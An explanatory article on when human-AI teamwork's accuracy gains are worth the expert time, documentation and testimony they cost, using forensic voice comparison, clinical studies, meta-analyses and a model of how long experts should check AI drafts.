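# When the cost of human-AI teamwork outweighs its accuracy gain: expert time, documentation and court testimony

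## How can a more accurate answer cost too much?

Experts in medicine, policing and the courts increasingly work with decision support systems, which are software that gives an expert a prediction, a score or a draft while the expert remains responsible for the decision. For example, a radiologist may look at a program's marks on a scan before writing the report. Researchers usually ask whether the expert and the software make fewer errors together than either makes alone. But working together also takes time that some institutions urgently need for other work, so a small improvement in accuracy can take more time than it is worth.

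Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, illustrate the problem with a forensic laboratory that compares voices in short, noisy recordings of robbery calls with suspects' voices in interviews. The laboratory has an automatic speaker recognition tool. OSAC's *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), a proposed American standard, defines this as specialised software that compares speech samples and produces a numerical score. The laboratory also employs Clarice, a certified examiner, who checks the quality of each recording, looks for artefacts and writes up her assessment for the court.

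Clarice is highly accurate, and so is the tool on recordings that suit it. They usually agree on those recordings, so combining them is only slightly more accurate than using the better of the two. Each extra iteration takes up Clarice's scarce time. She has to document it well enough to survive legal and technical cross-examination and be able to defend it in court. This delays investigations and hearings. The laboratory therefore welcomes gains from teamwork when they take little extra work, but does not make them a target.

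Ferrario and colleagues give no measurements for this laboratory, but its routine resembles a real one. The Netherlands Forensic Institute explains on its public page *Automatic Speaker Comparison* that its experts use the software only alongside their own examination. In every case they test whether the software suits the recordings, and they interpret both results to reach one conclusion. The two results sometimes conflict. Van der Vloed and Cambier-Langeveld (2023) discuss how to handle this in *How we use automatic speaker comparison in forensic practice*, along with an appeal case in which the defence challenged the reliability of the comparison.

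### What a voice comparison produces

The tool in Clarice's laboratory reports a likelihood ratio. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, explain it as one probability divided by another. The first is the probability of the observed properties of the voices if one person produced both recordings. The second is the probability of those properties if two different people from the relevant population produced them. The relevant population is the group the caller would belong to if the caller were not the suspect.

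A ratio of 100 means that the observed properties are 100 times more likely if the suspect and the caller are the same person than if they are different people. The probability that the suspect is the caller also depends on the other evidence, so a ratio of 100 does not by itself make it 99%. A judge who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the suspect made the call should move to odds of 1 to 10 after learning that the ratio is 100. A ratio of exactly 1 would not change the judge's odds.

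Such a number is meaningful only under validated conditions, meaning the kinds of input on which the tool has been tested and may be relied on. For voices, the conditions include the length of the speech, the background noise, the telephone or microphone, the language and any disguise. Good results on half-minute telephone calls are little evidence of how the tool will perform on a five-second shout across a shop. Morrison and colleagues recommend that a practitioner who can neither find nor carry out a validation under sufficiently similar conditions should not run the comparison. Even when the tool is usable, the expert has to choose recordings that represent the conditions of the case. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024) point out in *From understanding to justifying* that overlooking a relevant condition can make the evidence look stronger or weaker than it is.

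These limits exclude a great deal of casework. Klug, Jessen and colleagues report in *Collection and analysis of multi-condition audio recordings for forensic automatic speaker recognition* that only 10–20% of speaker comparison cases at the German Federal Criminal Police Office over about fifteen years met the requirements for automatic analysis. The share fell in the last five of those years, possibly because police were sending in more voice messages, videos and surveillance recordings and fewer telephone calls. Klug and colleagues also cite tests in which performance dropped steeply when a recording held less than ten seconds of speech. Many short, noisy robbery calls would probably fail such requirements, so Clarice would have no automatic result to combine with her own.

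### When a team does better than both of its members

A human-AI team is an expert and an AI system that together produce one output under a fixed procedure. Changing the procedure makes a different team, and the two teams may differ in accuracy. For example, Clarice and the tool are a different team if she sees its score before listening to the recordings rather than after.

Complementarity means that the team makes fewer errors than the expert alone and than the AI system alone. Ferrario and colleagues state the condition in terms of three losses, where a loss is a measure of error over the same set of cases with known answers:

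L(team) < min{ L(expert), L(AI) }

Suppose that an examiner errs in 10 of 100 test comparisons and a tool in 8. A team that errs in 7 achieves complementarity. A team that errs in 8 does not, even though it improves on the examiner. The gross gain is the size of the improvement, the error of the better of the two working alone minus the error of the team:

gross gain = min{ L(expert), L(AI) } − L(team)

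In this small example it is 8 − 7, or one error per 100 comparisons.

Ferrario and colleagues find the bare condition a poor goal. It is a yes-or-no test, so a team passes whether it avoids one error in a million or halves the errors. It is also relative, so two bad judges can pass by being slightly less bad together. It leaves out what the improvement cost. An examiner can't check it while working on a case, because that requires knowing the true answer. A laboratory has to estimate it from past or test cases, with a record of the examiner's result, the tool's result and the joint result for each.

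Frequent agreement keeps the gross gain small because a team that adopts every answer its members share can differ from them only where they disagree. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) proves that such a team outperforms both members only if it corrects errors made by each. Always following one member would reproduce that member's error rate, so the team has to overrule each of them in some cases and be right often enough when it does. When the examiner and the tool agree in 94 of 100 cases, the team can do this only in the other six.

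### What the extra work consists of

Most of the extra work comes from review cycles. A review cycle is another pass over a case, by the same expert or a different one, after someone has reached a first conclusion. For example, Clarice starts one when she goes back to a recording because the tool's score surprised her, and a colleague starts one by checking her report.

Checks of this kind are already common. Gold and French (2019), in *International Practices in Forensic Speaker Comparisons*, surveyed 39 laboratories and individual practitioners in 23 countries, and 71.4% of those who answered the question had another analyst check and agree their casework. Among respondents whose conclusions went to a checker, about half said that the checker used the first analyst's findings to draw a separate conclusion, and 16% said that both analysts carried out complete, independent comparisons. When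 the two analysts disagreed, it was normally about the strength of the evidence, typically by one step on the scale, rather than its direction. If this pattern among human analysts also holds for an examiner and a tool, a typical cycle will adjust the wording of a conclusion far more often than it reverses one.

Teamwork of this sort has four main costs. It takes expert time, because a qualified person has to compare the results, work out why they differ and settle on one. It adds documentation, because an opposing expert must be able to reconstruct and challenge each step. If the case reaches a hearing, it adds testimony, because the examiner has to prepare an account of the tool's result and of the decision to follow or overrule it. It also delays other cases in the queue. The interaction cost is the sum of these four, measured against the best alternative, so it excludes hours that the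 laboratory would have spent anyway. The net gain is the gross gain minus the interaction cost, with both in the same unit.

Clarice's laboratory still reviews its work. Ferrario and colleagues attribute the laboratory's reliability mainly to safeguards such as peer review, proficiency testing, version control and rules about when the tool must abstain. These safeguards also take staff time, but they keep the work defensible across the whole caseload, and the laboratory would need them even if the human-AI pair never outperformed its better member. The extra cycles that the laboratory would run only to raise the pair's accuracy a little further may not be worth the time.

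### Many cases and few experts

The costs matter most in expert work where a limited number of qualified people handle a steady stream of similar cases and each case needs its own conclusion. Screening radiology and much laboratory work for the police fit this description. *Project FORESIGHT Annual Report, 2024-2025* (Speaker, 2026) compiled figures from 183 laboratories and laboratory systems, most of them in the United States. The median laboratory received about 251 drug cases, 73 DNA cases and 21 firearms cases a year per 100,000 residents. At those rates, a laboratory serving a million people would receive about 2,500 drug cases and 210 firearms cases a year.

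Clarice's high-volume laboratory is unusual for forensic voice comparison. Gold and French's respondents worked on an average of 40.4 cases a year, and the busiest worked on 175. The argument about throughput therefore applies more readily to drugs, DNA or firearms. Experts' time can still be scarce at these lower volumes, as OSAC describes the acoustic side of voice comparison as labour intensive, with a large share of human judgement.

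Firearms examination shows how scarce experts can be. "Firearms analysts are hard to come by," Orin Dym, who directs the crime laboratory of Bexar County in Texas, told KSAT (2025), a local broadcaster. The same people have to analyse the weapons and testify at trials. The laboratory's firearms backlog has grown for years, although the FORESIGHT report lists it among the laboratories that won an award for operating at 90% or more of peak efficiency. Poor management is therefore unlikely to be the cause. The report also cites a 2019 National Institute of Justice estimate that state and local laboratories across the United States were short of more than 900 positions.

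Washington State laboratories received an average of 628 firearms requests a year over four years and completed 418, OPB (2025) reported, a shortfall of 210 a year, or 840 over the period. By July 2025 more than 950 cases were waiting, a backlog that can delay trials. In Tennessee, firearms evidence takes 71 weeks on average against a target of eight to twelve, according to NewsChannel 5, and every fully trained examiner in the state unit was busy with rush or expedited cases. An employer who could hire at will would pay wages for an extra review cycle, but in laboratories like these, the extra review takes examiners' time away from other cases.

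### A laboratory with invented figures

This worked example of the costs uses invented figures for a laboratory modelled on Clarice's. The laboratory handles 1,000 cases a year, all within the tool's validated conditions, and both the examiner and the tool already give a result in every case. The extra step is reconciliation, which means comparing the two results, explaining any difference and agreeing on a single conclusion.

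| Invented input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cases a year | 1,000 |
| Tool alone | right in 96.0% (40 errors) |
| Examiner alone | right in 95.0% (50 errors) |
| Team | right in 96.5% (35 errors) |
| Cases in which tool and examiner disagree | 60 |
| Extra analysis per reconciled case | 40 minutes |
| Extra documentation per reconciled case | 50 minutes |
| Extra testimony work | 4 hours in 5% of reconciled cases, or 12 minutes on average |
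| Average extra time per reconciled case | 102 minutes |

The team achieves complementarity, with a gross gain of five fewer errors a year, or half a percentage point. A result counts as right here if it points towards the correct answer, same speaker or different speakers, however weakly. Either the examiner or the tool, but not both, is then right in each of the 60 disagreements. Since the tool makes ten fewer errors than the examiner overall, it must be right in 35 of them and the examiner in 25. Both are wrong in another 15 cases. The team's 35 errors are these 15 plus 20 disagreements that it settles wrongly. It settles the other 40 disagreements correctly, five more than if it had simply followed the tool.

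The team makes five fewer errors than the tool alone and fifteen fewer than the examiner alone. The definition compares the team with the better of the two. This is reasonable in the invented laboratory, because the tool's result is already on file and the laboratory could report it without further work. Real laboratories are more cautious. Every user of an automatic system in Gold and French's survey also carried out a human analysis, so a laboratory that has never considered reporting the tool's result by itself might think of fifteen as the relevant number.

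The hypothetical laboratory can reconcile all 1,000 cases or only the 60 disagreements. At 102 minutes per case, reconciling all of them takes 1,700 hours a year, roughly the working year of one full-time examiner, while reconciling only the disagreements takes 102 hours. Both policies avoid the same five errors, assuming that rechecking an agreed case never uncovers one of the 15 mistakes that the examiner and the tool share. If it sometimes did, reconciling every case would prevent more errors.

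## How much accuracy do experts and AI systems gain by working together?

In the invented laboratory, the tool alone makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases and the team makes 35, five fewer. How good this result is depends on how many of the 40 errors the team could have avoided. A team that chooses between the examiner's answer and the tool's can improve on the tool only when the tool is wrong and the examiner is right, because when both are wrong it has no correct answer to choose.

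A laboratory can work out this ceiling from the rate at which the examiner and the tool disagree and the difference in their accuracy. On a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. Let *a* be the share of cases in which only the better member is right and *b* the share in which only the other member is right. The disagreement rate is *a* + *b* and the accuracy gap is *a* − *b*. Subtracting the gap from the disagreement rate leaves 2*b*, so:

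ceiling on the gross gain = *b* = (disagreement rate − accuracy gap) / 2

In the invented laboratory, the expert and the tool disagree in 6% of cases, and the tool is one percentage point more accurate. The team can gain at most (6 − 1) / 2 = 2.5 points over the tool alone, or 25 fewer errors per 1,000 cases. It actually gains 0.5 points, a fifth of that maximum.

It would reach the ceiling only if the examiner knew which answer was right in every disagreement. Suppose instead that she overrules the tool 15 times and is right ten times. She removes ten errors and adds five, which gives the net gain of five. Even this takes some skill, because the tool is wrong in only 25 of the 60 disagreements (42%), so an examiner who overruled it at random would add more errors than she removed.

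### What lowers the ceiling

The ceiling also equals the better member's errors minus the errors that both members make. In the invented laboratory, that is 40 − 15 = 25. If the examiner's errors were unrelated to the tool's, both would be wrong in only about two cases in 1,000 (4% of 5%), and the ceiling would be 38. If the examiner failed on every recording that the tool got wrong, the ceiling would be zero, even though both were as accurate as before. Some overlap is likely because a noisy or very short recording is hard for both.

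A more accurate tool also lowers the maximum gain from working together. Suppose that an update halves the tool's errors from 40 to 20, the examiner's accuracy doesn't change, and the 15 shared errors remain. The examiner can now correct at most five of the tool's errors. Those five are also harder to find, because the tool is right in the other 35 of the 40 cases where she and the tool disagree. If she overruled the tool as often as before, she would probably make the results worse.

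### How close real teams come

Seven clinical studies show how close teams come to the accuracy ceiling in practice. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used real AI systems, and the other five used simulated ones. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* gives counts of who was right at each step, and the percentages and ceilings below are calculated from those counts.

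| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Team | Ceiling on gain (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 16.3 | +9.4 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 10.2 | +3.4 |
| Endoscopy for ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 12.0 | +1.6 |
| Capsule endoscopy for inflammatory lesions | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 8.9 | −0.5 |
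| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 14.4 | −3.0 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 9.9 | −3.6 |
| Endoscopy for bleeding risk | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 9.4 | −5.6 |

In all seven studies, the maximum possible gain in accuracy from teamwork was about nine points or more. Only three teams were more accurate than both the clinicians and the AI system working alone, and in those three studies the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI system. In the other four, the AI system was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and the clinicians' final decisions were less accurate than its answers.

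Across the four failed studies, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by trusting themselves too much. They kept a wrong answer against correct advice 1,339 times, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 169 times. The paper calls the failure in these studies a "dominance trap" and suggests that a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it, but these counts point to a different cause. Clinicians who held to their first judgement against the AI system were wrong in 649 of 1,059 decisions in the bleeding study, but in only 251 of 1,205 in the colorectal study.

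Excessive trust in the AI system is a problem in other settings. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI system was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the human raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The humans were right and the AI system wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a rule that chose between their answers could improve on the AI system's accuracy by at most 8.9 points. The best rule sent a question to the humans when the AI system's confidence was low relative to theirs, and it reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points is less than a twentieth of the maximum, and the experiment was too small to distinguish it from chance.

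The rule gained so little because the AI system was often about as confident when wrong as when right. Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI system's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. This raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI system's 37.7%. Nearly all of the reliable improvement came from questions the AI system had answered correctly. On those it had answered wrongly, the improvement was 5.3 percentage points and not statistically significant. Showing people the AI system's answers mostly helped them agree with it, which adds little for a laboratory that already has those answers. Specialists might have caught more of its errors than the public did.

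### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI systems alone and the two together. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

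On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two alone, teams averaged −0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to rule out an average of zero for them. Comparing voices to decide whether they match is much closer to a decision task.

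The relative strength of the two members mattered even more. Teams gained when the human was better alone (*g* = 0.46) and lost when the AI system was (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. People identifying birds alone were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73% and the team 90%. People spotting fake hotel reviews alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so misjudging when to trust oneself would directly lower the team's accuracy.

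All of these experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used AI systems that predate current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since done a meta-analysis of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the three researchers checked samples of the work. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this loss to −0.20.

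More capable AI systems have therefore not produced complementarity on average. The evidence for this is more limited than the number of papers suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI system's performance alone. The rest show whether AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI system. An institution may have reasons other than accuracy for keeping a person involved, but it would still need to compare the team with the AI system alone to know the gross accuracy gain.

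More encouragingly for a laboratory, teams did better when the human and the AI system handled different parts of a task. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants did, so trained examiners may do better than the average suggests. Both findings are correlations, and other features of the experiments might explain them. A laboratory also cannot convert *g* into errors avoided, because the meta-analysis combines accuracy with other measures of performance, including speed.

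The example of the invented laboratory is optimistic by these standards. Its team gains half a point of accuracy even though its tool is slightly better than its examiner, and teams in that situation have usually lost accuracy.

### Answers that neither member gave

The ceiling applies to teams that select one of two existing answers. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a team that exchanges information can also reach an answer that neither member proposed. This is easiest when the answer is a quantity. For example, if a manager predicts that a shop will sell 80 units, a program predicts 130, and the shop sells 100, the average of the two predictions, 105, is closer than either.

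*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which people managed stock with the help of a language model and a conventional planning method. These teams scored 0.534 on average across three problems. The better of the person and the language model scored 0.484 when each used the planning method without the other's help. The teams' advantage of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

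A team can also produce a new answer to a yes-or-no question by rejecting the one both members gave, perhaps because discussion prompts another look at the evidence. This is risky because the shared answer may be correct. In the spinal X-ray study, clinicians corrected ten errors they had shared with the AI system but abandoned 16 correct answers they had shared with it. In the colorectal study there was a net gain, as 245 shared errors were corrected and 173 shared correct answers were lost.

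For Clarice, a new answer would usually be a different strength of evidence. She and the tool may favour the same speaker, but the tool may report a likelihood ratio of 1,000 while she finds only moderate support. A joint conclusion of intermediate strength could be better than either without changing which side the evidence favours. Counting right and wrong answers would not show this improvement, so voice researchers also use a measure that accounts for the strength of each result.

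### Measuring voice comparison

Researchers commonly report two figures for a voice comparison system, one of which is the equal error rate. The system can label a pair of recordings "same speaker" if their score is above a threshold and "different speakers" if it is below. Raising the threshold makes the system miss more true matches but accept fewer false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system misses true matches and accepts false ones at the same rate.

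The other is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, give the formula, which averages a penalty over pairs with known answers:

Cllr = ½ × [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs ]

LR is the likelihood ratio that the system gave to a pair. A perfect system would score 0, and a system that always reported a ratio of 1, which provides no information, would score 1. The measure penalises confident errors much more than hesitant ones. If two recordings come from different people, a ratio of 2 wrongly favours the same speaker and incurs a penalty of 1.6, while a ratio of 100 incurs 6.7. If the recordings come from the same person, a ratio of 100 incurs only 0.01.

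The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) has no agreed threshold for good performance. Van Lierop and colleagues found values from 0.0002 to 0.98 in published work on speaker recognition. These differences may depend more on the recordings than on the systems, so a fair estimate of what an expert adds has to compare results with and without the expert's contribution on the same recordings.

### What phonetic analysis adds to automatic voice comparison

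Hughes, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping across feature spaces in forensic voice comparison*, made such a comparison with high-quality recordings of young men who spoke Standard Southern British English. Their best automatic system, which summarised the overall shape of the sound spectrum, had an equal error rate of 3.23% and a Cllr of 0.146. They then added measurements of formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract and a standard part of phonetic casework. They combined the two sources by fusion, in which a statistical model learns how much weight to give each one.

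Fusion helped very little. Of 24 combined systems, eight had a lower equal error rate than the corresponding automatic system, by at most 0.53 percentage points. Nine had the same rate and seven had a higher one. Only four lowered Cllr by more than 0.01. The likely reason is that formants and the overall spectrum carry overlapping information, since both reflect the shape of the speaker's vocal tract.

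The best combined system misclassified 14 pairs. Hughes and colleagues gave these pairs to two practising forensic voice experts without telling them the answers, and both experts classified all of them correctly by listening. They relied mainly on phonation, the way the vocal folds vibrate, which makes a voice sound creaky or breathy. The automatic system captured little of this information.

This suggests that an examiner could correct many of a tool's errors by listening, but it does not show that a team would gain that much. The experts heard only pairs that the system had got wrong, so the test could not measure how often they would have overruled a correct result. In casework, Clarice would not know which of the tool's results were wrong. Thirteen of the 14 pairs were recordings of different speakers, so an expert who tended to hear differences would have done well on them. Two speakers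 accounted for nine of those 13 pairs.

In *Do Long-Term Acoustic-Phonetic Features and Mel-frequency Cepstral Coefficients...*, Chan and Wang used recordings closer to casework, from 75 Australian men. Some pairs consisted of a telephone conversation and a mock police interview, and others consisted of recordings made about two weeks apart. They added pitch, formants and acoustic measures of voice quality to an automatic system, and repeated the test 30 times with different groups of speakers. Formants were the most useful addition.

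| Recordings compared | Automatic system: equal error rate | Automatic system: Cllr | With formants: equal error rate | With formants: Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two conversations, different sessions | 3.06% | 0.19 | 2.69% | 0.16 |
| Conversation and interview, same session | 5.63% | 0.21 | 4.89% | 0.19 |
| Conversation and interview, different sessions | 8.12% | 0.37 | 5.88% | 0.30 |

Chan and Wang conclude that the phonetic measurements brought no meaningful improvement, because Cllr never fell by more than 0.07. That seems right for the two easier comparisons, but in the hardest one the equal error rate fell by 2.2 points, a reduction of more than a quarter. A laboratory that mostly receives recordings like those in the hardest comparison might reasonably find the measurements worthwhile if they took little time.

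Software can track formants automatically, but human supervision, which takes a great deal of time, generally makes the tracking more accurate. Zhang, Morrison and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of telephone transmission on the performance of formant-trajectory-based forensic voice comparison*, tested both methods on recordings of 60 female speakers of Chinese. Human-supervised measurements always worked better than automatic ones, but in calls involving a mobile telephone, neither meaningfully improved on the baseline automatic system. For other recordings, the researchers judged that the high cost of skilled labour was "probably not warranted", because cheaper procedures already performed well.

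The same group found a clearer benefit in a second study, *Reliability of human-supervised formant-trajectory measurement for forensic voice comparison* (Zhang, Morrison and colleagues, 2013), in which four people each measured the formants three times. Fusing each person's measurements with an automatic system substantially improved the system's performance, although some people's measurements gave more consistent results than others'. The benefit therefore depends on the recordings and on who does the measuring.

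Hughes and colleagues used an older type of automatic system, as did Chan and Wang. In *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022) tested a system that uses a neural network to represent each voice. In realistic case conditions, its Cllr values were substantially lower than the researchers would have expected from earlier technology, including that older type. With a minute of speech from a male caller, Cllr was between 0.07 and 0.09, which leaves little for an expert to improve. With only five seconds, it was between 0.33 and 0.38.

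Short recordings like the robbery calls in Clarice's laboratory therefore leave the most room for improvement. But they also give the examiner less to hear, so she may struggle with the same recordings as the tool. The fusion studies don't show how often this happens, because they combined sets of measurements rather than an examiner's conclusion with a tool's.

### Why face comparison may offer more

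Face comparison looks more promising because experts and algorithms perform at a similar level but appear to work differently. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compares 16 individual forensic examiners, 19 forensic laboratories, 37 super-recognisers (people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces) and ten deep neural networks on a very difficult international proficiency test.

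Super-recognisers, forensic examiners and neural networks achieved similarly high accuracy. Super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently, and tended to say that two photographs showed the same person. Forensic examiners worked slowly, had no such tendency and were more careful about how much confidence they expressed. The neural networks differed from both human groups.

For a given rate of disagreement, teamwork can add more accuracy when the examiner and the algorithm are similarly accurate. If they are equally accurate and disagree on 10% of pairs, each is right on half of those pairs, so working together can add at most five percentage points. If one is eight points more accurate than the other, the same 10% disagreement allows a gain of at most one point over the better of the two. They are also more likely to fail on different photographs if they work in different ways. In the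 voice studies, by contrast, the formants and the automatic measurements largely described the same property of the voice, and the automatic system usually performed much better.

But an examiner and an algorithm can still fail on the same blurred photograph, even if they use different methods. To find the most accuracy they could gain by working together, a laboratory would need to have both judge the same test pairs independently, then count the pairs that only the less accurate one gets right.

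## Does checking an AI system take experts more time or less?

AI assistance can shorten expert work, in which case even a small accuracy gain may require no extra time. An expert who starts from a draft or a list of warnings has less to produce herself. But she has to check the AI system's output, which sometimes takes longer than doing the work unaided.

### The four parts of assisted work

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, divides assisted work into four parts: instructing the AI system, waiting for its output, checking the output and repairing any errors. The first three parts limit the possible speedup, even if the output never needs repair. If a task takes H minutes unaided, and instructing, waiting and checking take P, L and V minutes, the assisted expert can be at most H / (P + L + V) times as fast.

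The time needed to review an AI system's work can severely limit how much it speeds up an expert. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average for a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it (Patwardhan et al., 2025). GPT-5 produced an attempt in about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times as fast as the expert. But Lijo calculates that an expert who reviewed every attempt could have worked at most 3.6 times as fast as before, even if every attempt had been acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues put the speedup at only 1.12 times if the expert tries the AI system once and redoes every unsatisfactory attempt from scratch.

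An expert can always go faster by checking less. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. The first checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving both figures wrong. A time saving therefore means little without a count of escaped errors, the errors still in the work when the expert hands it over.

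### How long an expert should check

The longer an expert looks for an error, the likelier she is to find it, but each further minute helps less than the one before. Lijo describes this with a formula from search theory, which Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here s(V) is the chance of finding an error within V minutes if the draft contains one, and κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find it. If κ is five minutes, the expert finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen.

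How long she should continue depends on three other quantities:

- q is the probability that the draft contains an error.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error that she finds.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever has to spend them.

Finding an error saves c − R minutes. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than one minute on average. The saving shrinks as the search goes on, and it reaches one minute when the expert has checked for:

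V* = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm. The threshold q† ("q dagger") is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves, so an expert whose AI system errs less often should not check at all.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold q† is then 5 / 590, or 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the expert should check each one for 5 × ln(10 / 0.85), or about 12.3 minutes. She stops when the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error has fallen to q†, so 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking.

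Suppose the AI system improves and only 1% of its drafts contain an error. The expert should then check each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, but she still misses an error in 0.85% of drafts. A study that measured only the team's accuracy would find no benefit, although she now spends over 11 minutes less on each draft. She would miss fewer errors only if the AI system made them in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, if they were easier to find, or if she had a reason to treat missed errors as more serious.

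### What misplaced trust costs

These results assume that the expert knows the AI system's error rate. If she underestimates it, she stops checking too early. The table continues the example, with an error in 10% of drafts, and leaves out the time spent specifying and waiting.

| What the expert believes | Checking and repair | Drafts with an escaped error | Average later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
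| 10% of drafts contain an error (correct) | 13.3 min | 0.85% | 5.1 min | 18.3 min |
| 1% of drafts contain an error | 1.0 min | 8.5% | 50.8 min | 51.8 min |
| Every draft contains an error | 24.8 min | 0.08% | 0.5 min | 25.4 min |

The over-trusting expert appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, but causes almost 46 minutes of extra work later. The distrustful expert loses only seven minutes overall. An expert who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m adds κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes to the total, as long as she still does some checking. An expert who is unsure how reliable an AI system is should therefore lean towards checking too much.

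People sometimes become faster and less accurate with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) gave management consultants an ordinary-looking task, chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% answered correctly. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% answered correctly. Lijo points out that too much trust in the AI would explain this, but so would low stakes, since people who lose little by being wrong have little reason to check.

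Lijo separated these explanations in an experiment on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs of nine figures each. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it missed no wrong figures. When he gave it a rate of 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. Using the times in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes later. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference.

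However, the reviewer almost always checked either every figure or none, whereas the formula calls for a gradual increase in checking. The experiment also did not involve people, who may respond differently to a stated error rate.

### Where the checking model breaks down

The formulas assume that a draft contains at most one important error, that every repair succeeds and that the expert never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. They also assume that she decides in advance how long to check and gives other people's lost time the same weight as her own. Lijo tried two other relationships between checking time and error detection. The logarithmic rule for checking time did not hold under these alternatives, but over-trust still did not make the expert slower or more accurate in any of 12 comparisons.

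For forensic work, the most doubtful assumption is that an expert who keeps looking will eventually find any error. A noisy recording may mislead the examiner and the tool in the same way, however long she listens. If half of the errors in the example were impossible to find, the expert should check for 8.9 minutes rather than 12.3, because checking would be less productive. Errors would remain in 5.8% of drafts rather than 0.85%. In that case, a more accurate AI system would improve the quality of the work, because it would make fewer of the errors that checking can't catch.

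The error rate also differs between cases, so the same check can save time in some cases and waste it in others. In the invented laboratory, the tool is wrong in 4% of all cases. Suppose an examiner needs 40 minutes on average to check a result for errors. Checking every case then saves time only if missing an error leads to over 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) more work than repairing it. In the 60 cases in which the examiner and the tool disagree, the tool is wrong 25 times, and the required difference falls to 96 minutes. In the 940 cases in which they agree, both are wrong only 15 times, so the difference would have to exceed 2,500 minutes (about 42 hours), even if the examiner could find the errors she shares with the tool.

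Before an institution stops checking drafts, it needs evidence that their error rate is below the threshold. At the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example, it would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident of this. These must be the same kind of drafts it will stop checking, just as a voice tool's validation must match the conditions of the case.

### Tasks that became faster and more accurate

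Courts provide one of the clearest examples of AI assistance that saves time. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant the plaintiff a default judgment. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, verifying more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found that 4% of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment had defects that should have prevented it entirely.

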